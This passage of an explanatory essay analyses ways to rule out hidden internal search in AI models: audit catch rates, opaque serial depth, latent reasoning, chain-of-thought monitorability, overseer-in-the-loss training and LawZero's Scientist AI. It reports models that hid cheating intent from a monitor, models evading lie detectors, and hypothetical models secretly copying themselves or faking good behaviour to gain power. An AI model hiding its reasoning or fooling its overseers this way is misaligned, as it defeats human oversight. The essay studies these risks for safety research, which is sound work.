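If the audit catches only 30 per cent of the 300, it misses 210. The number of models that pass rises to 875. A clean result then lowers the original estimate only slightly, from 30 per cent to 24 per cent (210 ÷ 875).

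| Catch rate | Chance of search after a clean audit | Chance of search after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24% | 72% |
| 80% | 8% | 87% |
| 98% | 0.9% | 89% |

The last column quantifies the difference between detecting search and ruling it out. Even the weakest audit is informative when it reports search, because it rarely raises a false alarm. Its clean results are almost no evidence that search is absent, because it misses most models that do search. An audit has to catch about 98 per cent of those models to bring the probability of search after a clean result below 1 per cent.

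A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. Two independent audits that each catch 80 per cent of the models containing a search would together miss 4 per cent, and a model that passed both would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing one. But if both audits relied on the same wrong guess about how models represent plans, they would miss the same models, and that chance would stay near 8 per cent.

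False alarms affect a clean result less, but they determine how many acceptable models a developer throws away. They may also be more common than inspectors think. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to an experiment in which a brain scanner and the standard statistics of the time appeared to find social emotions in a dead fish. The paper recommends testing every explanation against a definite alternative.

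### Measuring the catch rate

Nobody knows the catch rate of any existing audit for internal search, but researchers could measure it with models in which they have put a search on purpose. A test might work like this:

1. Train some models to carry out a known search in their activations, for example by rewarding them for reproducing the intermediate steps of a search program. Train others to do the same tasks from stored answers or fixed rules.
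2. Use causal interventions to confirm that the first group's behaviour depends on the search and that the second group's behaviour depends on the stored answers or rules.
3. Mix the models, add some with random weights, and give them to inspectors who don't know which is which.
4. Count how many searching models the inspectors catch and how many of the others they wrongly report.

Some models for such a test already exist. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a set of slides on the Sokoban network, suggests using that network as a test case for automated interpretability. Researchers can also write a network's weights by hand so that it runs an algorithm they choose, as von Oswald and colleagues did for a step of gradient descent.

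Researchers have run similar tests for other hidden properties. In January 2026, Anthropic tested its audits on models it had trained to sabotage the company openly, and reported that the audits can catch them. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word, and recovered the word in most cases by translating the difference between each model's activations and the original model's. The same tool was worse than the best existing methods at detecting a more general kind of misalignment, so an audit's success with one property is weak evidence that it will succeed with another.

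Measuring an audit's catch rate convincingly would take many test models. If an audit catches all of 20 test models, its true catch rate could still be as low as 86 per cent, since an audit with that rate would catch all 20 about 5 per cent of the time. Showing to the same standard that the rate is at least 98 per cent takes about 150 models with no misses.

The hardest part would be making the test models resemble the real ones. People who plant a search will tend to choose a form they could recognize. A search that developed on its own may have an unfamiliar form, as the one in the Sokoban network did, and a deceptive model may have learned to hide its search. The measured catch rate is therefore likely to be higher than the true rate for the models that matter most. It also applies only to models whose training did not use the audit's results, because a model trained to pass the audit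 may learn to do so while still searching.

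## Limiting the hidden computation available for search

A developer can choose a network design that leaves little room for search, instead of inspecting the trained network for it. A long search takes many sequential steps, so the design allows only a few between one piece of readable text and the next. This limit depends on how the layers connect, not on the trained weights. Anyone who knows the design can therefore check it before training starts, when there is no deceptive model to interfere with the calculation.

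### Why a forward pass has a fixed depth

A transformer has a fixed number of layers. Each layer works only with what the layer below computed for the current token and, through attention, for earlier tokens. Within the network, information can therefore move up through the layers or across to later tokens, but never back down. A model with 26 layers applies 26 layers of computation to each token, however hard the question is.

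How much a network can do in that time depends on how much of the work it can do in parallel. It can add eight numbers in three rounds, by adding four pairs at once, then two pairs, then one, and it can add 1,000 numbers in only ten. But if the task is to apply the SHA-256 hash to a string 1,000 times, using each result as the next input, nobody knows a way to skip any of the steps, so adding more neurons to each layer doesn't help.

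Complexity theorists study this difference with circuits, which are networks of simple operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) summarizes proofs that any transformer with a fixed number of layers can be matched by a circuit whose depth is constant or grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, depending on the assumptions.

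If some widely believed conjectures are true, circuits this shallow can't solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a reasonable time. One problem they can't solve would be planning in a Markov decision process, an environment in which fixed probabilities determine where each action leads. This comes close to proving that they can't do hidden planning, but it applies only to methods that must solve every case, for inputs of any size. It doesn't give the problem size at which a particular model would fail, and a model might still plan well in most of the situations it meets.

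A chain of thought removes the limit, because each token the model writes becomes input to the next forward pass. A model that writes 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 passes in sequence, and could work through the repeated hash by writing down each result. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) describes this as an opportunity for safety. If models have to write out their reasoning to do hard tasks, a monitor can read it and look for an intention to misbehave. The paper also warns that this opportunity may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it.

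### Counting the steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure how much a model can compute without writing out its reasoning. They treat the model's computation as one large circuit and mark the points that people can read, such as the tokens. The model's opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path that doesn't pass through a marked point. They prefer this to counting layers because it isn't always clear what counts as a layer, and some layers involve more steps than others.

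Many circuits can compute the same function, so the formal definition uses the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without a size limit, an enormous table of answers would make almost any model look shallow. Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the depth, which is what a developer needs for safety purposes.

In their calculation, a gate performs one operation on one or two numbers, such as adding them or choosing the larger. They illustrate it with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output:

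- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight and applies a simple fixed function, which takes 2 steps.
- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds them in pairs (2 steps) and applies the fixed function (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 3 steps.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. With 1,024 neurons in each hidden layer instead of four, each sum would take ten rounds instead of two, and the total would be 25. Making the layers 256 times as wide would therefore make the network less than three times as deep.

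The same method gives an upper bound of 4,490 steps for Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 layers. Twenty-two of the layers attend to only 512 tokens and contribute 169 steps each. The other four can attend to the whole text, up to about 32,000 tokens, and contribute 181 each. Reading the input and producing the output add 48. The largest model in the family has 62 layers and a bound of 11,662. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that does the calculation in seconds, though its bounds for these models are about 28 per cent higher than their hand-calculated ones.

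### Which text counts as readable

The result depends heavily on which points count as readable. To decide whether a point is readable, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest asking whether people can use the information there to answer questions about the model's reasoning, or whether training mainly pushed that information to resemble human writing. They acknowledge that both tests involve judgement.

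The AI safety organization Redwood Research has proposed a more specific rule. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, call their version NLS depth, where "NL" stands for natural language and "S" for separated. A point in the computation counts as readable only if it meets three requirements:

1. The model first learned to produce human-understandable material there, such as text, code or images.
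2. It can output only tokens whose meanings come from that training, apart from a few markers with a known purpose.
3. Nobody has modified the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

They add that training must not pass gradients back through the tokens, although they think the other requirements already imply this. Gradients would adjust the tokens to be useful to later layers, whether or not people could still understand the tokens.

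Without the third requirement, a developer could insert a natural language autoencoder, which translates activations into text and back, between forward passes. The model would then appear to reason in words, but the words would just encode its activations.

However, under this rule a point still counts as readable after ordinary training, even if reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into gibberish. A model could write out a long search in private jargon and still have a low NLS depth. Sheffield and colleagues accepted this because they wanted a measure that developers could calculate before training, when nobody can tell how legible the text will be.

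Some designs feed a blend of several likely tokens back into the model instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues count such blends as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and in practice only a few lines of reasoning seem to matter. Sheffield and colleagues disagree, because the model never saw anything like a blend in its original training. The stricter view seems safer for a condition on search, since a blend makes it easy for the model to consider several options at once.

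Redwood also allows more powerful gates, which can compute any function of two 32-bit values. Gemma's activations are 16 bits, so each 32-bit value can hold two of them, and each gate in the first round of a sum can combine four numbers. The table shows the count for one of Gemma 3 1B's 22 short-range layers.

| Part of the layer | Steps |
|---|---|
| Compute queries, keys and values (sums over 1,152 numbers) | 10 |
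| Match queries with keys | 9 |
| Scale the matches and turn them into weights | 2 |
| Combine the values from 512 tokens | 11 |
| Convert the result for the next part | 10 |
| Normalize it and add it to the earlier activations | 3 |
| Run the MLP | 28 |
| Total | 73 |

Each of the four long-range layers takes 79 steps, and producing a token takes 32. The bound is therefore

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

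This is less than half of Google DeepMind's figure for the same model, mainly because each gate counted here performs more computation. Numbers from the two methods are therefore not directly comparable.

For a standard transformer with L layers, activations of width d and a text of S tokens, Sheffield and colleagues give the approximation

NLS depth ≈ L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Take an invented model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens. Its depth is about 100 × (56 + 20 + 17) = 9,300. Doubling the width raises this only to 9,700, but doubling the number of layers raises it to 18,600.

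Among models with public weights, NLS depth mostly follows the number of layers, and it has grown slowly. None of these models that reason in written text has a depth above 17,000. Depth has risen roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. If this continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, Sheffield and colleagues expect depth to double every three or four years.

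The measure can also overstate how much hidden computation is available for search. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, has an unusually high measured depth because it repeatedly rescales small tables of 16 numbers, which accounts for 12,200 steps. These steps involve no learned weights and could hardly contain a plan, so Sheffield and colleagues regard the high figure as a flaw in their definition.

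### Designs that reason in activations

NLS depth could rise much faster if developers stopped making models reason through text. A latent-reasoning model feeds activations back into itself, so it can take many passes in sequence without writing anything readable. In Meta's COCONUT design, the final activations of one pass become the input to the next. If a model the size of Gemma 3 1B took 1,000 such steps, its depth would be nearly two million, over 100 times the highest figure for any open model that reasons in text.

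| Design | Longest path without readable text |
|---|---|
| Transformer with a written chain of thought | One forward pass |
| Looped transformer, which runs its layers k times per token | k forward passes |
| Recurrent network | Grows with the number of layers plus the number of tokens |
| COCONUT | One forward pass for every hidden step |
| Model with lasting memory that people can't read | No limit set by the design |

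A model can have a high NLS depth even if it writes ordinary text. The full-bandwidth transformer, a design from 2026, passes activations from token to token alongside the words. Someone who read only the words would have no reason to suspect any other reasoning. Several agents could also carry out a long computation together by exchanging activations, but communicating in text doesn't add to the depth.

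DiffusionGemma, which Google DeepMind released in 2026, shows how much the measured amount of hidden computation depends on what counts as readable. Most language models write one token at a time, but this one starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block repeatedly. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a blend of the tokens to which it assigns high probability. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated the model's opaque serial depth with and without the assumption that people can read this information.

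| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B, the matching ordinary model | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if the intermediate states are readable | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they are unreadable | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The highest figure is for the maximum of 48 revisions. DiffusionGemma usually stops after 12 to 16, which would make its depth about a third of that figure, but still several times that of Gemma 4.

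To test whether the lower figure was justified, Engels and colleagues limited the information the model could pass on. They kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position or, in another version, only tokens with a probability of at least 3 per cent. DiffusionGemma did as well as before on programming, mathematics and science tests, so it doesn't seem to need richer information. With the 3 per cent threshold, most of the remaining tokens were the same as or similar to words that ended up at or near that position.

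This is good evidence that the intermediate states are readable, at least in this model. Engels and colleagues warn that different training, such as a lot of reinforcement learning, could make them less so. Reading the states also doesn't reveal how the model gets from one to the next. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a text diffusion model whose first state reads "The answer is 8" and whose next reads "The answer is 7". The text doesn't show why the answer changed, and the model could have compared several solutions during that one step.

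### Searching in parallel

A depth limit restricts how many steps a network can take in sequence, but not how many options it can compare at once. Suppose a network has scored 10,000 possible plans. To find the best, it can compare them in pairs and keep the better plan from each pair, which leaves 5,000. The next round leaves 2,500, and after 14 rounds only one plan is left. Ten million plans would take 24 rounds. Gemma 3 1B has up to 1,954 sequential steps available, so this comparison would use only a tiny part of its depth.

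Gemma already makes a choice of this kind whenever it writes a token. If the program always takes the most likely token, finding the highest score among 262,144 options takes 18 of the 1,954 steps. Choosing among a very large number of options therefore takes little depth, although this choice isn't internal search under the wording proposed earlier.

Working out the consequences takes more computation. In a chess position with about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 900 ways to play the next two moves and about 590 trillion ways to play the next ten. For each extra move, a network that examined every line in parallel would need more depth, because each position depends on the one before, and 30 times as much width. It would run out of width first. If it considered only the two most promising moves at each turn, it would have just 1,024 lines to examine over ten moves.

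Trained networks confirm that a small number of layers does not rule out internal search. Leela's chess network has 15 layers, fewer than Gemma 3 1B, and looks several moves ahead in a single forward pass. The Sokoban network runs only nine layers of computation before each move, although it can also continue a plan from its memory. A limit low enough to exclude both networks would also exclude almost every useful language model.

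A depth limit restricts search in which each round of options depends on the results of the last, such as repeatedly finding a plan's weak point and revising the plan, hundreds of times over. Sheffield and colleagues argue that the most worrying tasks are of this kind. Their examples are a model that secretly starts running copies of itself inside a company and one that behaves well in training so that it can gain power later. Such a model could consider many strategies in parallel, but they think it would eventually have to develop one step by step.

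This seems right for an elaborate scheme in an unfamiliar setting, but deception doesn't always take that much computation. The agent in the nine-square grid only had to compare a few ways of spending five episodes to work out that it should cooperate until training ended. A model could make an equally simple comparison in one forward pass, and would need even less computation if it had already learned when to cooperate.

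A model might also spread a longer search over many passes by hiding intermediate results in its choice of words. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that transformers can do this undetectably, and they expect that a developer who deliberately trained a model to do it would eventually succeed. But so far, models have struggled to evade monitors on tasks they can do only with a chain of thought.

### Unwritten reasoning in current models

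AISI's mathematics tests showed that models can do more and more without writing anything down, even without a switch to latent reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than expected.

One cause seems to be better training on text. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model, the version trained only to predict text, has a lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Some changes in architecture also improve reasoning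 without a chain of thought. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, a post by draganover (2026), collects further evidence for the link with perplexity. It calls on all leading developers to publish their base models' perplexities and the length of the tasks their models can do without writing anything down, as OpenAI has done.

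It is less clear how much of the recent progress comes from greater depth. In September 2026, safety researchers said that OpenAI's Astra does less of its reasoning in visible text (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Some reports suggest that it is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that its computation is within a factor of two of the depth of GPT-4, a 2023 model. Sheffield and colleagues point out that OpenAI's other recent models may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as its predecessors.

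A modest increase in depth may have helped Astra do so well in AISI's mathematics tests, but the link with perplexity suggests that models also learn to make better use of the depth they have. If so, keeping depth constant would only slow the growth of hidden reasoning. Stopping it might require limiting how well the base model predicts text, which would restrict the model's abilities in general.

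## Training so that no internal optimizer develops

A network's design limits what it could compute, and training determines which of those computations it learns. A developer might therefore try to meet the condition by training models in a way that does little to favor search. If this worked reliably, inspectors would only need to confirm that a model doesn't search, which the developer would already have good reason to expect.

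### Making search less useful

Hubinger and colleagues suggested several ways a developer's choices could make a learned optimizer more or less likely. They offered theoretical arguments rather than experiments because they expected learned optimizers to appear mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019.

| Change to training | Learned search becomes | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower tasks | Less likely | Fixed rules can cover a small range of situations |
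| Tasks that don't benefit from modelling people | Less likely | Predicting people who plan may require machinery for planning |
| Penalty on computing time | Less likely | It pays to work out good rules in training and store them |
| Penalty on description length | More likely | A general search is shorter than a long list of answers |
| Memory that lasts from step to step | More likely | The network has more time to finish a search |
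| Optimization built in by the developers | Less likely | There is less left for a learned search to do |

Developers could keep tasks narrow by building many specialized AI services instead of one general system. This could remove the advantage of search, but it might require more training. In the toy model of search and training described earlier, with the same invented numbers, a single model that faces 100 kinds of situation does best by putting all 1,000 bits of training into search, which gives it 50 bits for each kind. If the developer instead divides the same training among ten models that each face ten kinds of situation, each model does best without search but gets only 10 bits for each kind. Matching the single model would take 500 bits for each of the ten, or five times as much training in total.

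A penalty on computation time discourages internal search, but a penalty on description length encourages it, and ordinary training already favours short descriptions. Developers add some of this pressure deliberately, for example by making parts of a network share weights. Some comes from the architecture, since neural networks tend to fit simple functions, and some from a network's limited size, which forces it to compress what it learns. Weakening these pressures would make search less likely to develop, but it would probably also make models generalize worse.

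The 2019 paper warns that if an optimizer develops despite a time penalty, the penalty may favour one that pursues a crude substitute for the intended objective, because the substitute takes less time to compute.

Gradient descent may also fail to find a search algorithm that would score well. It improves a network in small steps, so the first parts of the algorithm have to be useful before the rest exist, but Hubinger and colleagues thought that a large part might have to be in place before it brought any benefit. The Sokoban network suggests that this obstacle offers little protection, since its competing paths had formed within the first 1 per cent of training.

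Building optimization into a system doesn't reliably prevent its network from learning to search either. Leela has a tree search, yet its network learned to look ahead, perhaps because its developers trained it partly to imitate the results of tree search. One reader of the 2019 paper asked why building in the search would help if the danger comes from the learned objective. Another replied that the developers would at least know where the objective was and could try to constrain it. That would help align an optimizer, but the condition is supposed to make aligning one unnecessary.

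### The smallest circuit that solves a problem

Penalizing computation has received the most theoretical attention. In *Open question*, Christiano (2018) considered the extreme case, in which a developer finds the smallest circuit of logic gates that solves a problem. He asked whether this circuit could be a "daemon", the older term for a learned optimizer with goals of its own.

Christiano suspected that the smallest circuit for a task couldn't contain a daemon, an internal optimizer with its own goals. A daemon that makes good predictions only to survive has to decide whether to predict well. A smaller circuit could skip this reasoning and just predict well, without ever being able to decide otherwise. This is hard to prove because the daemon's reasoning about its goals might be so scrambled together with its useful work that no efficient procedure could extract the smaller circuit.

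Even if Christiano was right, the smallest circuit might still search. It would have dropped the reasoning about whether to cooperate, but would still need some way to solve the problem. Demski (2021), in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus*, points out that a table of answers grows exponentially with the size of the input. For a problem with 30 yes-or-no inputs, the table has over a billion entries. The smallest circuit won't use the table if some algorithm needs fewer gates, and much of classical AI consists of algorithms for avoiding such tables.

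Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) gives a counterexample to Christiano's conjecture. The argument goes as follows:

1. Take a large set of tasks for which the most economical method is to learn a solution on the spot, such as "classify this image according to these examples". A table of solutions grows with every task added to the set, while a learning algorithm stays the same size.
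2. Consider the smallest circuit that does well enough on average over the whole set. By assumption, it searches for a good policy for the task it has been given and then runs that policy.
3. Suppose that on at least one task, the policy it finds is deceptive. This could happen because the quickest way to find a policy may be to look for simple ones, and the simplest policy that does well may be a deceptive optimizer.
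4. Combine all the tasks into one. The combined task begins by drawing one of the original tasks at random, and the circuit then has to solve it.
5. Doing well on the combined task means doing well on average over the original set. The smallest circuit for the combined task is therefore the circuit from step 2.
6. Whenever the draw produces the task from step 3, this circuit runs a deceptive policy. So the smallest circuit for a single task can behave deceptively.

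The counterexample works because a small, fast search doesn't necessarily find small, fast policies. The developer has selected the outer circuit for small size and speed, but the circuit's own search criterion need not favor policies with those properties.

One commenter doubted step 2. People use machine learning because they can't write down a good image classifier directly, but the smallest circuit could contain one. Hubinger answered that this fails when there are enough different tasks. It is hard to see, for example, what would beat something like gradient descent at finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function. The commenter accepted that a lookup table wouldn't work but still expected a collection of good rules of thumb to beat learning. Another commenter noticed that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. It shows only that if the smallest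 circuit for a set of tasks can be deceptive, so can the smallest circuit for a single task. The argument therefore depends on such a set existing, which nobody has proved.

Step 2 is already a problem under a ban on search. If the tasks involve acting, a circuit that compares policies by their results and runs the best one violates the ban, even if every policy it finds is harmless.

Christiano later called the counterexample reasonably convincing, but he didn't give up on penalizing computation. In the counterexample, the search inside the circuit produces the deceptive policy. If developers had a safe and competitive method of searching for models, they could reward a model for using the same method whenever it had to run a search of its own. Christiano was unsure whether this would work.

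These results also don't apply directly to ordinary training. As another commenter noted, a network's architecture fixes how much computation it does, and gradient descent favours small weights rather than small circuits.

Developers could penalize both a program's running time and its description length. In one standard version, doubling the running time adds the same penalty as adding one bit to the description. Storing a ten-bit answer then adds a penalty of 10, and so does computing it in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 steps, so only longer computations are penalized more than storing the answer. A harsher penalty on time would lower this limit, but Demski doubts that it would exclude dangerous thinking. A human brain does at most a fixed amount of work for each word or movement it produces, so a penalty that allows long outputs would also allow human-like intelligence. A program that has to run for years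 could also spread a harmful computation thinly over the whole period.

### Putting the overseer's verdict into the loss

Hubinger proposed using inspection during training as well as after it. The overseer estimates the probability that the model meets the condition, and training rewards a high estimate:

total loss = task loss − overseer's probability that the model does no search

Gradient descent then favours models that do the task well and satisfy the overseer. Hubinger describes several ways training could still produce a dangerous model, and his buffer and oversight gradient requirements are meant to prevent them.

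Suppose a model without search passes inspection, and a single update then turns it into a deceptive optimizer that can fool the overseer. The overseer would approve both versions and get no warning. The buffer requirement rules this out, because training must pass through harmless models that fail the condition or the check before it can reach a dangerous one. "No search" should meet this requirement fairly well, since models probably learn simple, harmless searches before they learn to deceive anyone. But overseers may not be able to inspect a large model after every update, so the buffer has to span many updates. That is hard to guarantee, because a small change to a network's weights can change its behavior a lot.

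Alternatively, the model may start attempting deception, but so clumsily that the overseer notices. Training then changes the model in whatever way raises the overseer's estimate fastest, which may be to make it better at deception. From the outside, it would look as if the overseer had found a problem and training had fixed it. For this reason, Hubinger doesn't count dangerous models as part of the buffer even if the overseer can detect them. He also warns against taking comfort in early successes, because a more capable model may be able to hide its deception from the start, even if a weak model's deception is always obvious.

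Training can also enter the buffer and continue towards a dangerous search, even though the overseer already objects to the harmless search the model has learned. The oversight gradient requirement rules this out, but it is hard to meet for "no search" because the task itself may reward searching. Suppose a slightly deeper search lowers the task loss by 0.05 and lowers the overseer's estimate by only 0.02, which adds 0.02 to the total loss. The total loss still falls by 0.03, so training deepens the search.

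Finally, training could begin with a dangerous model. Hubinger thinks this is very unlikely for a network with random weights, because deception requires some understanding of the training process. It is more likely when developers start from a pretrained language model, which may have learned to plan before the overseer first inspects it.

### Learning to satisfy the detector

One reader raised a more basic objection to Hubinger's approach. Training on the overseer's verdict produces a model that appears acceptable. If it isn't, the developer has only made its faults harder to detect.

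Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the overseer only has to be right until the model becomes deceptive. Before then, the model isn't trying to fool anyone, so the only problem is ordinary overfitting, in which training exploits accidental flaws in a measurement. He thought this problem was solvable, and hoped to make it easier by checking a condition that is simple to verify, such as myopia.

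This reply is less convincing for search, which is hard to verify. The invented numbers below illustrate what could happen to a model that has learned a useful, harmless search.

| Possible change | Task loss | Overseer's probability of no search | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the search as it is | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| Remove the search | 0.60 | 0.95 | −0.35 |
| Give the search a form the overseer doesn't recognize | 0.32 | 0.95 | −0.63 |

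Training favours a harmless model that searches and that the overseer accepts, because this model has the lowest total loss. The model doesn't need to deceive the overseer. Hubinger's scheme assumes that this never happens, since it requires the overseer to be right about every safe model. If the search later became dangerous, the overseer might be unable to notice.

Experiments with other kinds of detector show that a model trained against a detector can learn to evade it. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalized a reasoning model when a monitor detected plans to cheat in its chain of thought. Under strong pressure, the model learned to leave its intentions out of its written reasoning and still cheated often. When researchers trained language models against lie detectors, some models became more honest and others learned to evade the detector, depending partly on the detector's accuracy and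 on how far training let the model move from its starting point. None of these detectors looked for internal search, but one that did would probably be less accurate than a lie detector, because examples of internal search to test it on are harder to produce than examples of lies.

### Removing preferences instead of search

The Scientist AI proposal avoids this problem by not relying on a detector. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, give a non-technical overview of the design, which they are developing at Bengio's non-profit, LawZero. They divide agency into three components, each a matter of degree:

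- **Affordances** are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others, all else being equal, and to act accordingly. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing.
- **Intelligence** is the ability to learn, remember and reason.

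Fornasiere and colleagues want AI systems that are as intelligent as possible but have few affordances and hardly any goal-directedness. They argue that a system without preferences would have no reason to use its abilities in any particular direction, however intelligent it was. By their definition, a classifier trained in the standard way has no preferences, but it does have them if its developers give one class double weight. A language model trained only to predict text isn't goal-directed as a predictor, though it can easily become goal-directed through reinforcement learning or the software around it.

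Human text is a problem for this plan because people write to persuade, entertain or get things done, and much of what they write is false. LawZero therefore intends to rewrite the training data to attribute claims to their sources, a process it calls contextualization. For example, the false claim that the Sun revolves around the Earth would become a true statement that Ptolemy wrote this. If the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, an ordinary model might start to repeat them. A model trained on contextualized data would instead learn more about the people who make such claims, and would have to infer the shape of the Earth from all the evidence.

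In their July 2026 technical paper, Bengio and colleagues allow only direct measurements, computational results and proven statements to appear in the data as facts. Everything else appears as something that someone said. They also rule out starting from an existing language model, so a developer couldn't turn a current model into a Scientist AI by training it further.

The system has an estimator, which gives probabilities, and a generator, which proposes hypotheses, explanations and lines of reasoning for the estimator to assess. Only the estimator has to be neutral. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that the generator may sometimes produce misleading or even self-serving arguments, because it can act on them only if the estimator approves. They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier can make good use of a powerful but untrusted prover.

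The design allows both parts to search. It replaces the requirement of "no search" with "no preference over outcomes", and the estimator's learning method is meant to meet that requirement.

### Consequence invariance

The estimator starts with random weights, so it has no coherent goals at first. Training moves it towards an ideal scientist who cares only about understanding the world and has no dangerous goals. Consequence invariance, the rule that the effects of a prediction must never influence training, is meant to prevent the estimator from acquiring goals along the way. The rule excludes standard reinforcement learning and any objective that rewards the estimator for expected future success.

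However, a prediction can change what it predicts. If a trusted system announces that a bank will probably fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure. An estimator that ignores this effect will make mistakes, but one that accounts for it may have an incentive to choose self-fulfilling predictions. LawZero's answer is to ask only hypothetical questions in training, such as "If you announced a 90 per cent chance of failure, how likely would failure be?"

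In a hypothetical case, a bank has a 5 per cent chance of failing if an AI system announces that the risk is 5 per cent, and a 90 per cent chance if it announces 90 per cent, so either announcement would be accurate. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest choosing between them by a rule that ignores the consequences, such as taking the one that commits to the least about the future. Bengio and colleagues have separate code make the choice, using explicit, audited criteria that may favor the safer announcement.

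Fornasiere and colleagues say that evaluating such counterfactuals accurately is an open problem. The system can make only one announcement, so no one can directly observe what would have happened if it had made a different one.

The July paper turns consequence invariance into a mathematical condition. It considers every way of relabelling possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. If σ is such a relabelling and Q_t is the Predictor (the paper's name for the estimator) after t steps of training, the condition is

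probability of moving from σQ_(t−1) to σQ_t = probability of moving from Q_(t−1) to Q_t

Swapping equally likely futures must not change how training proceeds, apart from swapping the labels. Training that rewarded a Predictor for bringing about one future instead of another would violate this requirement.

In one of the paper's examples, a marker moves left or right along a line, with probabilities that depend on what the Predictor announces. A Predictor steering the marker to +5 would announce "right" whenever the marker was left of +5. But left and right are mirror images, so a Predictor that is itself invariant has to treat them symmetrically. If it pushes right from +3, it has to push left from −3, so it can't steer the marker to +5 from everywhere. It could still steer towards 0, because reflection leaves 0 unchanged. The protection therefore depends on how many symmetries the world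 has, which the paper doesn't analyse.

### A bound on dangerous Predictors

Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if deploying it would raise the odds of a specified harm above a set limit, even with a guardrail that withholds risky answers. They sort Predictors into bands with similar training loss, and prove that at every step of training

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

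R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a million. If C is instead a billion, the bound is 1, which gives no assurance.

The proof takes a few lines because the overall probability is an average over the bands. Showing that R and C are small is harder, and the paper gives arguments for this but no proof. R should be small because serious harm would require the Predictor to give false reassurance on many related questions, and random errors rarely produce that pattern. C should be small because training contains no signal that points towards harm.

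An inner optimizer is the hardest case for this reasoning. One short search procedure could produce many coordinated errors, just as a short maze-solving program can produce the right turns for every maze. If search also improved predictions, training might favour networks that contain it, and C could be large even though nobody rewarded harm.

Bengio and colleagues answer that the bound holds whatever causes the errors. They argue that an inner optimizer would have to either appear in the system's stated reasoning or sustain a rare pattern of wrong answers. But they accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in words. The strength of the guarantee depends on the size of C, for which the paper gives no measured value. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero's announcement of the paper, says the team has proposed experiments to test its assumptions but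 reports no results.

### The missing theory

A theory of when training produces optimizers would make all these methods easier to assess. In the 2021 prospectus, Demski considers the lack of such a theory the core of the problem. He complains that researchers try to block the particular scenarios the 2019 paper used to make learned optimizers seem plausible. One person he spoke to thought that the problem arose only when training rewards the pursuit of goals, and that a pure text predictor like GPT was therefore safe. But ruling out one reason to expect optimizers doesn't show that none will develop.

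Demski's basic argument for concern doesn't depend on a specific account of how a harmful optimizer would develop. A large enough space of possible models contains some harmful optimizers. Training selects the few models that score very well, and some of those optimizers will score very well. So there is some chance that training selects one, and nobody knows how to show that the chance is small.

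The obvious approach is to argue that optimizers are more complicated than harmless models, because they need goals and planning as well as knowledge of the world. Demski replies that a model of a world full of people already has to describe goals and planning, so pursuing goals and planning of its own may take very little extra. Adding a short piece of code might even be enough to turn any harmless model into a treacherous one.

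One commenter objected that ruling out optimizers shouldn't be a priority without a positive reason to expect them. Demski conceded that he had overstated his case on this point. The commenter also thought that researchers should understand the phenomenon better before formalizing it. The Sokoban studies have since provided some of that understanding, but only for one small network, and they don't let researchers predict which other networks will learn to search.

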